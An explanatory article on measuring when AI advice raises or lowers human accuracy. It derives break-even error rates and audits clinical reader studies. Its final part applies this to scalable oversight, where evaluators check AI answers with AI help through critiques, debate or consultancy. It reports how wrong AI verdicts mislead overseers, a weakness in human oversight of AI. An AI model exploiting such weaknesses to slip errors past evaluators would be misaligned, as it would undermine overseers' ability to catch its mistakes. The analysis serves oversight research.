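Language models add written reasons, and Song's experiment suggests that better reasons make wrong diagnoses more convincing. Most randomised trials of language models have used written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. In that study, however, the AI made suggestions during a simulated consultation, while physicians were still gathering information. A physician who gets a suggestion that early may not yet have an opinion to defend, and a wrong suggestion could also change which questions they ask the patient.

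ChatGPT-5.1 is the newest language model in these experiments, but the investigators inserted the errors that physicians saw. The model's own mistakes may be more or less convincing than the inserted ones. The chest-imaging experiment comes closer to measuring the loss from a recent model's own errors, because readers answered before and after they saw ChatGPT-5's suggestions. The model was wrong on 24 of the 100 cases. Comparing how many correct answers readers gave on those 24 cases before and after would measure the loss directly.

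## Finding the AI error rate at which help turns into harm

If readers lose accuracy when the AI is wrong, an AI that is wrong often enough will do more harm than good. The break-even error rate, e*, is the rate at which gains and losses cancel. It follows from the formula for the average change in accuracy, (1 − e)G − eL. To make a lost correct answer count more than a gained one, multiply the loss by the harm weight, w. The weighted change is zero when (1 − e)G = weL, and solving for e gives:

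**e* = G/(G + wL)**

In the hoarseness study, G was 14.7 percentage points and L was 8.7. If a lost correct answer counts the same as a gained one (w = 1), the break-even error rate e* is 14.7/(14.7 + 8.7), or 63%. If it counts five times as much (w = 5), e* is 14.7/(14.7 + 43.5), or 25%. The AI was wrong in 33% of readings, so the card helps overall if w = 1 but harms if w = 5.

Both weights are only illustrations. A hospital that has no weight in mind can calculate the break-even weight instead. Readers gained a net 79 correct answers when the AI was right and lost a net 23 when it was wrong, so the benefit disappears if each answer in the net loss counts about 3.4 times (79/23) as much as each answer in the net gain.

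This version of the formula applies w only to the net loss on AI-wrong cases. Readers also abandoned 15 correct answers when the AI was right. If w applies to every correct answer that became wrong, the break-even weight is 99/43, or 2.3, which is the ratio of beneficial to harmful switches that Hou and colleagues published. The two versions differ much more in the PulmoFoundation trial, where the break-even weight is about 57 with net figures and 15 with individual switches. But 20 of the 32 harmful switches in that trial happened when the AI label was right, so the label probably didn't cause most of those 20. Net figures are therefore safer for crossover studies.

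### How precise is the break-even rate?

The published 95% confidence intervals for the hoarseness study are 6.8 to 23.6 points for G and 1.2 to 18.6 for L. The table combines them as if the two estimates were independent.

| Harm weight | Break-even error rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 36% to 93% |
| 2 | 46% | 22% to 86% |
| 5 | 25% | 10% to 72% |
| 10 | 14% | 5% to 56% |

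The break-even weight at the study's own error rate is just as uncertain, with an interval from about 1.2 to 26. The true intervals may be somewhat narrower, because readers who follow the AI more tend to gain more when it is right and lose more when it is wrong, and e* depends only on the ratio of gain to loss.

Investigators who have the individual answers can do better with a bootstrap that recalculates e* for each sample. In some samples, the loss will be zero or negative. If readers in those samples still gain when the AI is right, the AI helps at any error rate below 100%, so e* should be recorded as 100%.

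The AI's error rate is also uncertain. In 195 later patients from the same hospital, the hoarseness AI was wrong on 33%, with an interval from 26% to 39%.

### Seven other clinical studies

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives the eight-cell counts for seven studies in which clinicians answered alone and then with AI. The figures below are calculated from those counts.

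| Task | AI error rate | Gain | Loss | e* at w = 1 | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 20% | 2.8 | 6.5 | 30% | 1.8 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 30% | 12.1 | 4.4 | 73% | 6.5 |
| Spine X-rays | 22% | 9.8 | −7.8 | none | none |
| Bleeding risk on colonoscopy | 17% | 7.5 | 8.3 | 47% | 4.5 |
| Inflammation on capsule endoscopy | 19% | 4.8 | 6.7 | 42% | 3.0 |
| Ulcerative colitis activity | 20% | 4.6 | 10.2 | 31% | 1.8 |
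| Colorectal lesions | 27% | 8.5 | 10.3 | 45% | 2.2 |

At equal weights, the AI helped in all seven studies. At a weight of 5, it would have helped in only two, the ECG and spine X-ray studies, so the conclusion for the other five depends on the weight chosen. In the spine study, clinicians improved even when the AI was wrong, so the formula gives no error rate at which the AI becomes harmful, though some of that improvement may have come from looking at the X-rays a second time.

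Only the spine and colorectal studies used a real AI. In the other five, the investigators chose the error rate, so a hospital would have to compare e* with its own system's error rate.

### Prevalence, missed disease and false alarms

The simple formula combines missed disease and false alarms, but the balance between them depends on how common the disease is. With the hoarseness card, readers' sensitivity for precancerous or malignant lesions rose by 21.1 percentage points and their specificity fell by 2.5. In the study, where 16% of readings involved such lesions, readers recognised 27 more lesions and raised 17 more false alarms. If only 1% of patients had such lesions, the same changes would mean about 2 more lesions recognised and 25 more false alarms per 1,000 patients.

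Decision-curve analysis provides a way to weigh these against each other. Vickers and Elkin introduced it in *Decision curve analysis* (2006) to evaluate prediction models by the consequences of acting on them. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give its central formula, written here with t for the weight on false alarms:

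**net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − t × (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)**

The weight t comes from the threshold probability, the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor would act. Suppose a doctor would do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. The threshold is then 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so t is 1/9 and a missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary biopsies. Net benefit is measured in true positives, so a value of 0.07 is equivalent to finding 7 diseased patients per 100 with no false alarms.

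To connect this with AI errors, let p be the prevalence, m the share of diseased cases the AI misses, and f the share of healthy cases it flags. Gd and Ld are readers' gain and loss in sensitivity on diseased cases, and Gh and Lh are their gain and loss in specificity on healthy ones. The weighted change in net benefit is:

**p[(1 − m)Gd − wmLd] + t(1 − p)[(1 − f)Gh − wfLh]**

The weight t sets the relative importance of false alarms and missed disease, and w sets the relative importance of losses and gains. When w is 1, the expression is the ordinary change in net benefit.

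In an invented screening programme, 50 of 10,000 women have cancer. The AI misses 10% of cancers and flags 10% of healthy women.

| Women | Number | Change in correct readings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, flagged | 45 | +6 points | 2.7 more cancers found |
| Cancer, missed by AI | 5 | −20 points | 1 fewer cancer found |
| Healthy, not flagged | 8,955 | +1 point | 90 fewer false alarms |
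| Healthy, flagged | 995 | −15 points | 149 more false alarms |

Overall, readers using the AI find 1.7 more cancers and raise about 60 more false alarms, or about 35 for each extra cancer. If a missed cancer counts as much as 50 false alarms, the AI has a net benefit equivalent to finding 0.5 extra cancers. If it counts as much as 20, the AI does more harm than good.

Misses and false alarms have separate limits that depend on each other, so there is no longer a single break-even error rate. If one missed cancer counts as much as 50 false alarms, and everything else is unchanged, the AI could flag up to 11.6% of healthy women or miss up to 13.9% of cancers before the benefit disappeared. AI products can differ by more than these margins. For example, *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* found that three AI systems for chest X-rays produced between 0.065 and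 0.147 false positives per examination.

CT screening for lung cancer shows a similar trade-off. The review *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection* reports that AI help raised radiologists' sensitivity for lung cancer by 3 to 7 points and lowered their specificity by 6 to 8, when nodules rated "probably benign" or more suspicious on a standard scale counted as positive. If sensitivity rose by 5 points, specificity fell by 7, and 1% of people screened had cancer, radiologists would find 5 more cancers per 10,000 people screened and raise 693 more false alarms, about 139 for each extra cancer. Whether that is acceptable depends largely on what follows a false alarm, since an early repeat scan does much less harm than a biopsy.

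A hospital doesn't need a statistically significant result to choose whether to use an AI tool. Vickers and colleagues point out that in classical decision theory, the best option is the one with the highest expected benefit, whatever the P value. A wide interval is mainly a reason to consider collecting more data.

### Would a worse AI have the same gain and loss?

The formula for e* assumes that G and L don't change with the error rate. They may, because a worse AI makes different mistakes and readers may trust it less.

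The hoarseness data allow a rough check of the first problem. A less accurate AI would also fail on some of the cases this one got right. Unaided readers were right on 55% of those cases, compared with 39% of the cases this AI got wrong. If readers switched answers at the same rates as before, the loss on the additional errors would be about 13.8 points instead of 8.7, and the break-even error rate at equal weights would fall from about 63% to 58%. The change is modest, but the calculation can't account for the possibility that a different AI's errors could be much more believable.

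A change in trust shifts the break-even error rate, e*, only if readers also become better or worse at telling right output from wrong. If readers follow a poor AI half as often, whether it is right or wrong, G and L both halve. The average benefit or harm is then smaller, but it changes sign at the same error rate.

*Effect of human-AI Interaction on detection of malignant lung nodules* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) compared two AI models of different accuracy. Thirty readers first judged 120 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer, without AI. The investigators then divided the readers into two groups of equal skill, and each group read the X-rays again with a different model. The readers didn't know that there were two models.

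| | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity per lesion | 0.53 → 0.63 | no improvement |
| Specificity | 0.88 → 0.94 | no improvement |
| ROC area | 0.77 → 0.82 | 0.75 → 0.75 |
| Followed the AI's suggestion by changing a reading | 67% of 334 cases | 59% of 386 cases |

The sensitivity and specificity figures come from RSNA's *High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection*. Practice is unlikely to explain the improvement, because both groups read the X-rays twice and only one improved. Readers followed the weaker AI in 59% of cases, so they weren't simply ignoring it.

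Chang Min Park, who led the study, attributes the difference between 67% and 59% to trust. But the same difference could arise if readers treated both models the same way. Suppose they follow 75% of right suggestions and 40% of wrong ones from either model. They would follow 67% overall if 77% of the suggestions were right, and 59% if 54% were. To find out whether trust changed, investigators would need to know how often readers followed right and wrong suggestions separately.

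An AI that is less accurate than clinicians can still help them if it is right about different cases and they can often tell when to follow it. In three of the seven studies above, the AI was slightly less accurate than the clinicians, yet they did better with it. For colorectal lesions, the AI was right 73% of the time, clinicians alone 77%, and clinicians with AI 80%. Park's other conclusion, that AI helps only when it is at least as accurate as the reader, therefore doesn't hold in general.

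Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their own counts give little support for it. They see the trap in the four studies where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians and the clinicians with AI did worse than the AI alone. When the AI was wrong, clinicians abandoned 9% to 15% of their right answers in those four studies, and 10%, 22% and 36% in the other three. The larger problem in the four studies was that clinicians rejected good advice. In the knee MRI study, they kept their own answer over the AI's 238 times when they were wrong and 202 times when they were right.

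A better AI can also lower accuracy because people count the same evidence twice. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models a person who combines her own evidence with an AI's. If both rely on the same shadow on an X-ray, the AI's agreement adds little, but she may treat it as independent confirmation. When the overlap is large enough, a somewhat more capable AI can make her less accurate. But the effect can be small. By the model's formula, a person who is right 76% of the time alone, fully trusts the AI, and already has 80% of the AI's evidence would drop to about 75.4% with an AI that is right 64% of the time.

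Comparing aids with different error rates avoids the assumption that G and L are fixed. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) pooled 12 experiments on automated aids for the US Federal Aviation Administration. It estimated that an aid improves performance once it is right more than 65% of the time (95% confidence interval 39% to 72%), which is a break-even error rate of 35% (28% to 61%). The experiments differed in much besides the aid's reliability, and the result may not apply to diagnosis, but it is a reason to be cautious about the 63% from the hoarseness study.

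### Measuring the curve directly

Investigators can test the assumption by extending the two-group comparison suggested earlier for enriched case sets. They could randomly assign readers to an AI that is wrong in 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of cases. Every group would read the same core set of cases, including some the AI gets right and some it gets wrong, with and without the AI's output. A practice session with the correct answers shown afterwards would let readers learn how reliable their AI is.

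The core cases give a separate G and L for each group. Putting these into (1 − e)G − weL gives one point on the curve per group, and the curve crosses zero at e*. The groups' error rates should lie on both sides of the expected crossing, so that e* can be estimated without extrapolating.

This design isolates the effect of trust, because the core errors are the same for everyone. To learn how the different mistakes of a worse AI affect readers, investigators could use several real versions of a system, such as an early and a late one. They can also vary misses and false alarms separately. Poller, Zheng and colleagues showed readers 120 mammograms without computer marks and then with four combinations of marks. The marks covered 90% or 50% of the abnormalities, with 0.5 or 2 false marks per image. Outside medicine, Bartlett and McCarley gave people aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the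 time and found that the two more reliable aids improved discrimination (*Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*).

Such a study has to be large because average accuracy changes slowly with the AI's error rate. With the hoarseness study's G and L, it falls by only 0.23 points for each extra percentage point of AI error. If the average effect has a standard error of 3 points, as in that study, the crossing point has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, even if the slope is known.

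### Should losses caused by AI count more?

Some people would give a lost correct answer a weight above 1 even when the clinical consequences are the same. They can argue that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, and that a hospital is responsible for the errors a tool introduces. The patients who lose a correct diagnosis are also usually different from those who gain one, so the gains don't compensate them.

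The opposing view is that a missed cancer does the same damage whatever caused it. Net benefit reflects this view because it counts outcomes regardless of their cause. In the hoarseness study, about 12 in 100 readings went from wrong to right and 5 went from right to wrong. A patient who didn't know which group she would be in would have good reason to choose the clinician with the card.

A weight above 1 also makes the decision depend on whether the hospital already uses the card. If each right answer lost counts five times as much as one gained, a hospital without the card would reject it, because the 5 losses outweigh the 12 gains. With the same weight and evidence, a hospital already using the card would keep it, because removing it would cause 12 losses and only 5 gains.

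A more serious concern is that an AI's errors may fall mostly on patients with one skin colour or those imaged on one scanner, who could be harmed even when the average result is favourable. Raising w is a crude remedy because it penalises every loss equally, including those spread evenly over all patients. Calculating e* separately for each group would show whether the AI helps the patients it most often gets wrong.

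Equal weights are therefore the better starting point when the errors are equally serious. When they aren't, the weights should reflect the difference, but only once. If t already makes one missed cancer count as much as 50 false alarms, raising w because missed cancers are serious would count the same harm twice.

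## Reporting the analysis and judging a published one

Some investigators publish only the average result, or only how often readers followed wrong output, although they have the answers needed to calculate the loss. A report needs to include at least:

- where the AI-wrong cases came from (the AI's own errors or injected ones), how the investigators chose them, and how many patients and readings each type of error involved
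- the rule for calling an AI output right or wrong
- the eight-cell counts, given separately for patients with and without the disease
- accuracy without and with AI for each type of AI error, with confidence intervals that allow for variation among both readers and cases
- whether the investigators planned the analysis before they saw the answers

A data file with one line per reading would be better still, because anyone could then apply a different definition of an AI error.

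### What four rows of counts can show

Even an incomplete set of counts can be informative. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial AI system on X-rays of 48 children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic disease that makes bones fragile. Seven radiologists looked for fractures in 336 images, first alone and then, eight weeks later, with AI. The AI was wrong on 60 images.

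The paper reports how many answers the average radiologist changed, whether each change was right, and whether the new answer agreed with the AI. A new answer that is wrong and agrees with the AI means that the AI was wrong too. By this kind of reasoning, the published averages can be sorted into four groups:

| Images | Number | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
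| Fracture, AI flagged it | 119 | 3.6 | 11.9 | +7.0 points |
| Fracture, AI missed it | 29 | 4.9 | 2.1 | −9.4 points |
| No fracture, AI flagged nothing | 157 | 3.1 | 19.0 | +10.1 points |
| No fracture, AI flagged one | 31 | 1.6 | 3.9 | +7.4 points |

Across the 60 images the AI got wrong, clinicians' accuracy falls by only 0.7 points, because a 7-point rise in specificity on the images the AI wrongly flagged largely offsets a 9-point fall in sensitivity on the fractures it missed.

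Pauling and colleagues conclude that radiologists can work effectively with an AI that is less accurate than they are, and the rise in average accuracy per image from 84.6% to 91.6% supports this. The table gives less support to their suggestion that radiologists understood when the AI was performing poorly. Specificity rose by similar amounts whether or not the AI had flagged the image, so the radiologists may just have become more reluctant to call a fracture in the second round. That reluctance could also explain part of the fall in accuracy on fractures the AI missed. Because everyone read without AI first, we can't separate such a shift from the effect of the AI.

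The paper doesn't divide the unchanged answers in the same way, which would have taken only two more columns. Without that division, readers can't calculate how accurate the radiologists were on the images the AI got wrong, or what share of their correct answers they abandoned.

### What regulators and guidelines ask for

FDA lists its 2022 guidance on computer-assisted detection as final, but the guidance is not binding. It does not cover devices that FDA classes as diagnostic, combined detection and diagnosis, or triage, so it excludes many current AI products.

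Several of the FDA guidance's recommendations would help measure the loss. FDA recommends comparing reading with and without the device, specifying the statistical analysis in advance, and reporting confidence intervals that account for variation among readers and cases. It also recommends separate results for groups of cases that could affect performance. Its examples include lesion size, lesion type and scanner, but not whether the device was right. The guidance doesn't recommend reporting readers' accuracy separately for right and wrong device output, and it doesn't mention automation bias.

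Makers may enrich a case set with diseased patients or with cases that clinicians find difficult, but FDA does not recommend choosing cases by how the device performed on them. Following this advice leaves the number of AI errors in the set to chance, which makes the loss in accuracy from those errors harder to measure. The advice is sensible for a study meant to estimate the average benefit. A maker could measure the loss in a separate study, and FDA offers to review protocols before a study begins.

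A binding regulation for some detection devices, including software that analyses mammograms for breast cancer, requires evidence that the device improves readers' performance in the intended population. A device can meet that requirement even if readers do much worse on the cases it gets wrong.

CONSORT-AI is a checklist for reporting randomised trials of AI, published by Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*. Two of its 14 AI items come close to the subject:

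- Item 19 asks authors to describe the results of any analysis of "performance errors" and how they identified the errors. Authors who did no such analysis should justify its absence.
- Item 5(vi) asks authors to explain how the AI's output contributed to decisions. The accompanying explanation adds that they should report any difference between how people were meant to use the output and how they did.

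A performance error is a failure of the AI to perform as expected, and Liu and colleagues let investigators specify which failures count. A trial report could therefore satisfy item 19 by listing the AI's mistakes without describing how clinicians responded to them. No item mentions automation bias or requires clinicians' unaided accuracy on cases the AI got wrong. Most reader studies are not randomised trials of patient care, but investigators can still use the items when reporting them.

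*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (DECIDE-AI; Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) applies to small, early studies in which the AI affects the care of real patients, so it doesn't cover reader studies on stored images. Its main topics include safety and human factors, but a comparison group is optional because the experts who wrote it thought that early studies often don't need one. They also discussed an item on users' trust in the AI but left it out because there was no accepted way to measure trust in clinical AI. They attribute the omission to a need for research rather than a lack of interest.

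STARD-AI is the reporting guideline closest in subject to a reader study. It adapts STARD, a general checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, to AI. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published it in September 2025 as *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, too late for many of the studies described here to follow.

Even when researchers state that they followed one of these guidelines, readers still need to look for the numbers in the paper. Vasey and colleagues warn that following their guideline doesn't show that a study's methods were good.

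### Auditing the fetal ultrasound study

*AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, published in July 2026, is useful to audit because it reports what readers did when the AI was wrong. Thirteen American physicians read 750 still images with and without a commercial system, Sonio Suspect, at least 28 days apart. The software checks for eight abnormal findings, such as a missing stomach bubble or major heart vessels in the wrong position. With AI, average sensitivity rose from 54.2% to 88.5% and specificity from 80.7% to 87.9%. At least one author is affiliated with Sonio, the system's maker.

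**Number of AI errors.** The AI disagreed with the reference standard in 12% of cases, which is 90 images if each case is one image. The paper classes 26% of these errors as false negatives (about 23 images) and 64% as false positives (about 58), which leaves about 9 unexplained. They may be images for which the software reported that it could not analyse a finding, or 64% may be a misprint for 74%.

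These were the AI's own errors, but the case set was not typical of practice. A third of the images were abnormal, and the investigators chose them so that each finding appeared about equally often. The balance between misses and false alarms would differ in ordinary screening.

It helps to check how a study decided that the AI was wrong. Here, three experts decided by majority whether each image showed the finding. They saw only that image, without the rest of the examination or the eventual diagnosis, so some of the AI's apparent errors may be the experts' mistakes.

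**Check the percentages.** Several don't agree with each other:

| Published figures | Problem | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors: 26% false negatives, 64% false positives | Add up to 90% | Unclear |
| AI false positives: readers followed 76%, did not follow 30% | Add up to 106% | The 30% belongs to the false negatives |
| AI false positives that readers got right: 23% in one sentence, 24% in another | Differ | 24%, which fits with 76% |
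| ROC area with AI: 90.9% in the results, 90.0% in the discussion | Differ | 90.9%, which fits the reported rise of 21.9 points |
| 250 abnormal and 500 normal images: "1:3 ratio" | The ratio is 1:2 | One image in three was abnormal |

None of these slips changes the main result. They matter more for the analysis of AI errors, because the paper gives only percentages there, and readers can't tell which percentages are right without the counts.

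How much accuracy readers lost when the AI was wrong depends on how often they were right about the same images without it, which the paper doesn't report. Readers followed the AI in 70% of its false negatives and, if the likelier figure is right, 76% of its false positives, so with AI they were right in about 30% and 24% of those cases. The next table shows the loss for some possible values of their accuracy without AI.

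| AI error | Right with AI | If right without AI | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negative | 30% | 54%, as on all abnormal images | 24 points |
| False negative | 30% | 30% | none |
| False negative | 30% | 15% | −15 points |
| False positive | 24% | 81%, as on all normal images | 57 points |
| False positive | 24% | 50% | 26 points |
| False positive | 24% | 24% | none |

The overall averages can't narrow this down, because the AI-wrong images are such a small part of the set that unaided readers could have been right on all or none of them and still produced the published sensitivity and specificity. In principle, the result on false negatives could be anything from a 70-point loss to a 30-point improvement. The losses of 24 and 57 points are probably too high, because the AI-wrong images were probably harder than average. A loss of zero on false positives is also plausible, since the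 screening readers tested by Taib and colleagues, working alone, cleared only 21% of the healthy women whom the AI had flagged.

The investigators have the missing answers, because every physician read every image without AI. They could fill in the eight-cell table from their 9,750 pairs of answers without another reading. They offer to share the data on reasonable request.

**Comparing the interpretation with the results.** The discussion says readers "corrected" the AI and suggests that it prompted them to re-evaluate difficult cases. But a physician who spotted an abnormality the AI missed may have seen it just as she would have without the software. The published figures don't show which explanation is right.

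The paper also lists the findings on which readers most often correctly rejected the AI's false positives, including a missing or unequally sized heart ventricle, and describes these findings as easy to correct once someone looks. But the ventricle finding also ranks first among the false positives that readers followed. It probably appears on both lists because the AI raised many false alarms about it. Judging how well readers resisted those alarms requires the share they followed for each finding. Specificity for the ventricle finding fell slightly, by 0.5%, while overall specificity rose, which is some sign that readers did not resist them well. The discussion nevertheless states that specificity improved for all findings.

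The follow rates of 70% and 76% have no confidence intervals. They are based on only about 23 missed findings, which is few however many physicians read them. Some of these findings may come from the same fetus, because the 750 images came from 287 examinations. The methods section does list readers' adherence to wrong output as an endpoint, but labels it exploratory. The rates therefore justify a proper analysis but are too preliminary to build on.

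The study does provide good evidence that these physicians detected more abnormalities on still images with the software. The order of the sessions isn't reported, so practice may have contributed, but it is unlikely to account for a 34-point rise in sensitivity. It is unknown whether the AI's errors made the physicians less accurate, or by how much.

### Questions to ask of a paper

1. How many different patients did the AI get wrong, and how many of those errors were missed disease?
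2. Did the AI make these errors itself, or did the investigators write them?
3. How often were readers right about the same cases without AI?
4. How many answers went from right to wrong, and how many from wrong to right?
5. If the paper reports that readers "followed" or "corrected" the AI, does it know what they thought before they saw the output?
6. Would the confidence interval still hold for new patients, or only for new readers?
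7. Did the investigators plan this analysis before they saw the answers?
8. Do the percentages add up, and are they the same in the abstract, the results and the discussion?

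## The same analysis for people who check AI work with AI help

Companies that build AI models ask people to judge the models' answers, and use these judgements to train the models and to test their safety. As the answers get longer and harder to check, researchers have begun to give the evaluators an AI assistant, an approach known as amplified or scalable oversight. The assistant can raise evaluators' average accuracy while leading them to accept mistakes they would have caught alone. The parts of a reader study correspond like this:

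| Diagnostic reader study | Checking AI work |
|---|---|
| Case: one patient's images | An answer, program or claim produced by an AI |
| Reader: a clinician | The human evaluator |
| AI output: a mark, score or diagnosis | The assistant's verdict or critique |
| Reference standard: biopsy or follow-up | Expert labels, an answer key or a planted fault |
| AI false negative: a missed tumour | The assistant finds no fault in a faulty answer |
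| AI false positive: a false alarm | The assistant objects to a sound answer |

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked online workers whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. The reference standard was the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers. The AI assistant, also a Gemini model, produced web search results, quoted evidence, reasoning about each claim and a verdict.

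The assistant's verdict was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences. The main analysis covered the 280 on which it was least confident, where it was right on only 60.5%. It therefore made about 110 natural errors in that set, far more than most diagnostic studies contain. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of the assistant's output or none of it. The table shows three of them. The 45% is calculated from the other published figures.

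| What raters saw | Right when the verdict was right | Right when the verdict was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

With the full explanation and verdict, raters' accuracy rose about 15 points when the assistant was right and fell about 16 when it was wrong, so the break-even error rate is about 47%. The assistant was wrong on 39.5% of these sentences, and average accuracy rose slightly, though not significantly. The loss when the assistant was wrong was significant (P < 0.001), but the statistical model accounted only for differences between raters, so this P value applies only to these sentences.

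Evidence without a verdict appears to be the better design, since it helped when the assistant was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong, but the 64.0% doesn't show that raters could resist misleading evidence. The second column classifies sentences by a verdict that this group never saw, and Jain and colleagues point out that the evidence may have been sound even where the verdict was wrong.

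The assistant also made about 125 errors on the other 1,638 sentences, where it was more confident. The split by right and wrong verdicts leaves out these errors, although people could find confident errors the hardest to resist.

Wrong verdicts with reasoning still made raters significantly less accurate even when they could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right. Practice changed the results more. In a later round with the same pool of workers, unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen to 74.1%, and evidence no longer clearly helped. Showing everything, including the assistant's confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. So a gain or loss measured on new evaluators may not apply to the same people a few months later.

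### Wider sets of questions

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) asked participants questions on general knowledge, long texts and deception. Participants saw the two most likely answers from GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% on 46 questions that the model got right. It also rose from 19.3% to 24.6% on 76 questions that the model got wrong, but this change could be due to chance.

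The paper calls this pattern over-reliance, partly because participants adopted a suggestion in 61% of the readings where the model was wrong. But it measured no loss in accuracy. Participants working alone were right on only 19% of those questions, so they had little to lose, and one of the two suggestions could be right even when the model's main answer was wrong.

A larger project, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), did find a loss. It collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether a robot's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. One form of help showed raters three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, in random order and with reasons. In the other, Gemini split the question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about, which raters could edit. The accuracy figures are for the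 most common answer among three raters, and some numbers in the table are calculated from the published ones.

| | Three candidate answers (Sonnet) | Question in parts (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| AI error rate | 34.7% | 36.6% |
| Gain when the AI was right | 7.3 points | 11.5 points |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Loss when the AI was wrong | 16.1 points | 14.4 points |
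| Average change | −0.8 points | +2.0 points |
| Break-even error rate | 31% | 44% |

Average accuracy barely changed, but raters lost a net 40% or more of their right answers on the questions the AI got wrong. Sonnet's error rate was slightly above its break-even rate, and Gemini's was below.

Raters recognised 89.7% of the unsafe robot plans without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with the question split into parts. With help, they became more accurate on the safe plans.

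These comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomised experiment because Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and can't confirm that they assigned people at random. They also defined "AI wrong" by the answer the model gave on its own. For two groups of questions, that model could search the web but the assistant helping the raters could not. Raters may therefore have seen wrong advice on questions counted as "AI right", which would make the gain look too small.

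The team found and corrected two data problems that are worth checking for in any such study. On one set of questions, the unaided group had about seven answers per question and the aided groups about three. Voting is more accurate with more answers, so the unaided group looked better than it was. On another set, the software discarded 25.8% of the unaided group's answers because of their format, but almost none from the group that saw questions in parts.

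### Arguments, debates and critiques

In a "consultancy" experiment, one adviser argues for an answer that the investigators have assigned. That answer is wrong half the time, so consultancy is an injected-error design. In a debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers. One is always right and the other wrong, so debates have no separate AI-wrong cases. Investigators can still compare judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy when they work alone.

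*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports consultancy results by whether the adviser argued for the right answer. When human advisers argued for the wrong answer, judges were still right 60% of the time. The judges' overall accuracy of 74% implies about 88% when advisers argued for the right answer. Without the judges' unaided accuracy, we can't tell how much of the 28-point gap comes from right advice helping and how much from wrong advice hurting. Wrong advice may not have lowered accuracy at all. With debates between humans, judges were right 84% of the time.

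AI advisers had the opposite effect in that study. Judges did better when the AI argued for the wrong answer, because 2023 models argued badly for false claims. That result is a poor guide to newer models. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that human judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. Since the consultant was wrong half the time, the loss in accuracy when it was wrong must have been 2.8 points larger than the gain when it was right. But the gain could have been 5 points and the loss about 8, or 30 and about 33. Distinguishing these cases requires accuracy before and after the consultancy, reported separately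 for right and wrong consultants.

Debate has not always helped. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), showing judges arguments for both answers did not significantly change their accuracy.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used a sequential design. Each of 192 people answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, discussed each with an older OpenAI chatbot, and answered again. The chatbot's own answer was wrong on exactly one of each person's four questions. Overall accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the chatbot's 75%. On the question the chatbot got wrong, 72 of the 192 people (37.5%) were right after the discussion. If they had started at 55% on those questions too, their accuracy fell by about 18 points.

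But in 20 of the 72, the chatbot had supported the right answer during the conversation. The chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so investigators should classify the advice each person actually received.

Half the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers. They were not clearly more accurate than the others overall, but they were more accurate when the chatbot's own answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues describe this second result as exploratory.

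Shi and colleagues summarise research on CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques pointing out possible bugs in code. According to their summary, the critiques improved people's performance, but people with critiques did no better than the model alone. That comparison leaves out how many more bugs people miss when the critique misses them, and how much sound code they reject because of a false criticism.

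*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) illustrates why both figures matter. Five reviewers checked AI-generated adverts for scenes that showed the product incorrectly. With AI findings on screen, a majority marked 58% of scenes as wrong. With the findings hidden, reviewers marked 26% on average. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first is based on a majority vote and the second is an average. Even with a fair comparison, the extra marks could be real faults that the AI helped reviewers notice or false alarms that they accepted. Measuring reviewers' accuracy separately on right and wrong AI findings would distinguish between these explanations.

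### False findings given to an AI reader

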